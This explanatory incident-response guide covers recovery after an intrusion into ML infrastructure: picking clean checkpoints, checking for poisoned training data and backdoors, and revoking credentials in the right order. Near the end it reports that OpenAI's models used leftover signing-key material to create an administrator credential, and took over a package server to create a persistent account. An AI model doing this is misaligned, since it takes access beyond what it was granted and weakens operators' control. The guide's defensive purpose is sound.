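The finished model's digest can't reveal tampering during training, so the team has to check what went into the run:

1. List every run that was active during the intrusion, and every later run that used data, code or checkpoints from that period.
2. Compare each job definition with the version the team approved, including its settings, its identity and the digest of its container image.
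3. Compare the training data with digests from before the intrusion, and check which version each run actually read.
4. Look through the logs for changed permissions, unexpected restarts and writes to the checkpoint folder.
5. Choose a checkpoint from before the intrusion, confirm its digest, and resume training with verified data and code on rebuilt machines.

To choose a safe checkpoint to restart from, the team needs to know when the intrusion began. Suppose a training run lasts from 1 to 20 July and saves a checkpoint at the end of each day. Investigators find that the intruder arrived on 11 July, so the team goes back to the checkpoint from 10 July and repeats ten days of training. If the investigators later find that somebody used a stolen key on 6 July, the team has to return to the 5 July checkpoint and repeat fifteen days. The team may waste less computation if it waits until the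 starting date is reasonably certain.

The date on a checkpoint file does not prove that the file is clean, since an intruder may have overwritten an old checkpoint or planted data before the checkpoint was saved. The team also has to find and check any models that other teams fine-tuned from the suspect model or trained on its answers.

### Where no reliable check exists

If a company didn't record the data it used to train a model, it can't establish afterwards whether that data was clean. Retraining on the data it has now doesn't answer the question, because that data may contain the same poison. Even with the original data, a second run may produce slightly different weights because GPUs don't always perform calculations in the same order, so a difference between the two models doesn't prove tampering.

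Data collected during the intrusion is also difficult to check. A dataset of customer conversations may have no earlier version to compare it with, and a few hundred altered examples could look like ordinary entries. If the intruder couldn't reach the system that first recorded the conversations, the company can compare the dataset with that system's records. Otherwise, it is safer to leave out everything collected during that period.

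A digest can't show whether somebody copied a file, because copying a file doesn't change it. Hugging Face checked network records for copying from its internal database and found no sign of bulk extraction. Small transfers are harder to spot in such records. The company should assume the intruder has any secret stored in the four downloaded repositories.

If the organisation can't check a model, it has to decide whether to discard it or accept the risk of keeping it. A model that only sorts support messages may be worth keeping, but keeping an agent that can run commands or spend money is hard to justify, because a backdoor in it could do much more harm.

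### The order of response

An organisation can't check its files reliably while the intruder can still change them. The response should normally follow this order:

1. Disconnect infected machines from the network, but leave them running if possible, since switching them off erases the evidence in their memory.
2. Pause releases and training runs, and save copies of logs and disks.
3. Revoke every exposed credential, working from a clean machine.
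4. Remove any accounts, devices or access rules that the intruder created.
5. Rebuild the infected machines and give them new credentials.
6. Check images, packages, models and training runs, then resume publishing.

The team should isolate the machine before revoking credentials because malware may react to revocation, as the Tensorlake malware does, or steal the replacement credentials. But the team should not spend hours studying the machine before it revokes anything, because isolation doesn't stop the thief from using credentials they have already copied.

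Revocation has to cover every credential that the infected machines could read, not only those the intruder is known to have used. LiteLLM left one exposed key active, and an attacker used it 136 days later. According to Delinea, Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the intruder had not reached, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

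Delinea argues that so many credentials had to be replaced because long-lived, shared credentials make it impossible to prove what an intruder did not reach. The company sells credential-management software, so it has a commercial interest in that argument, but the 136 keys in one object support it.

An organisation should first revoke credentials that can create other credentials. The intruder at Hugging Face stole a key for signing identity tokens and used it to make valid tokens. Revoking those tokens one at a time would have been useless while the signing key still worked. The intruder also created cluster tokens that lasted 24 hours. Temporary credentials like these may keep working after the owner revokes the credential that produced them, in which case the owner has to block them separately or wait for them to expire.

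OpenAI's systems are an example of incomplete clean-up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July one of the company's models found signing-key material that earlier agent activity had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

The fourth step is to check for access that survives a change of keys. Delinea reports that the intruder used a stolen network key to enrol devices in Hugging Face's private network 181 times. Replacing that key stops new enrolments but may leave existing devices connected. OpenAI also found lasting access on 5 July, after its models had taken over an internal package server and created a persistent user account on it. OpenAI staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the models' credentials.

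If the checks find an altered release, its users need the version numbers, the digests and the exact times it was available, because they may have to run the same checks themselves.
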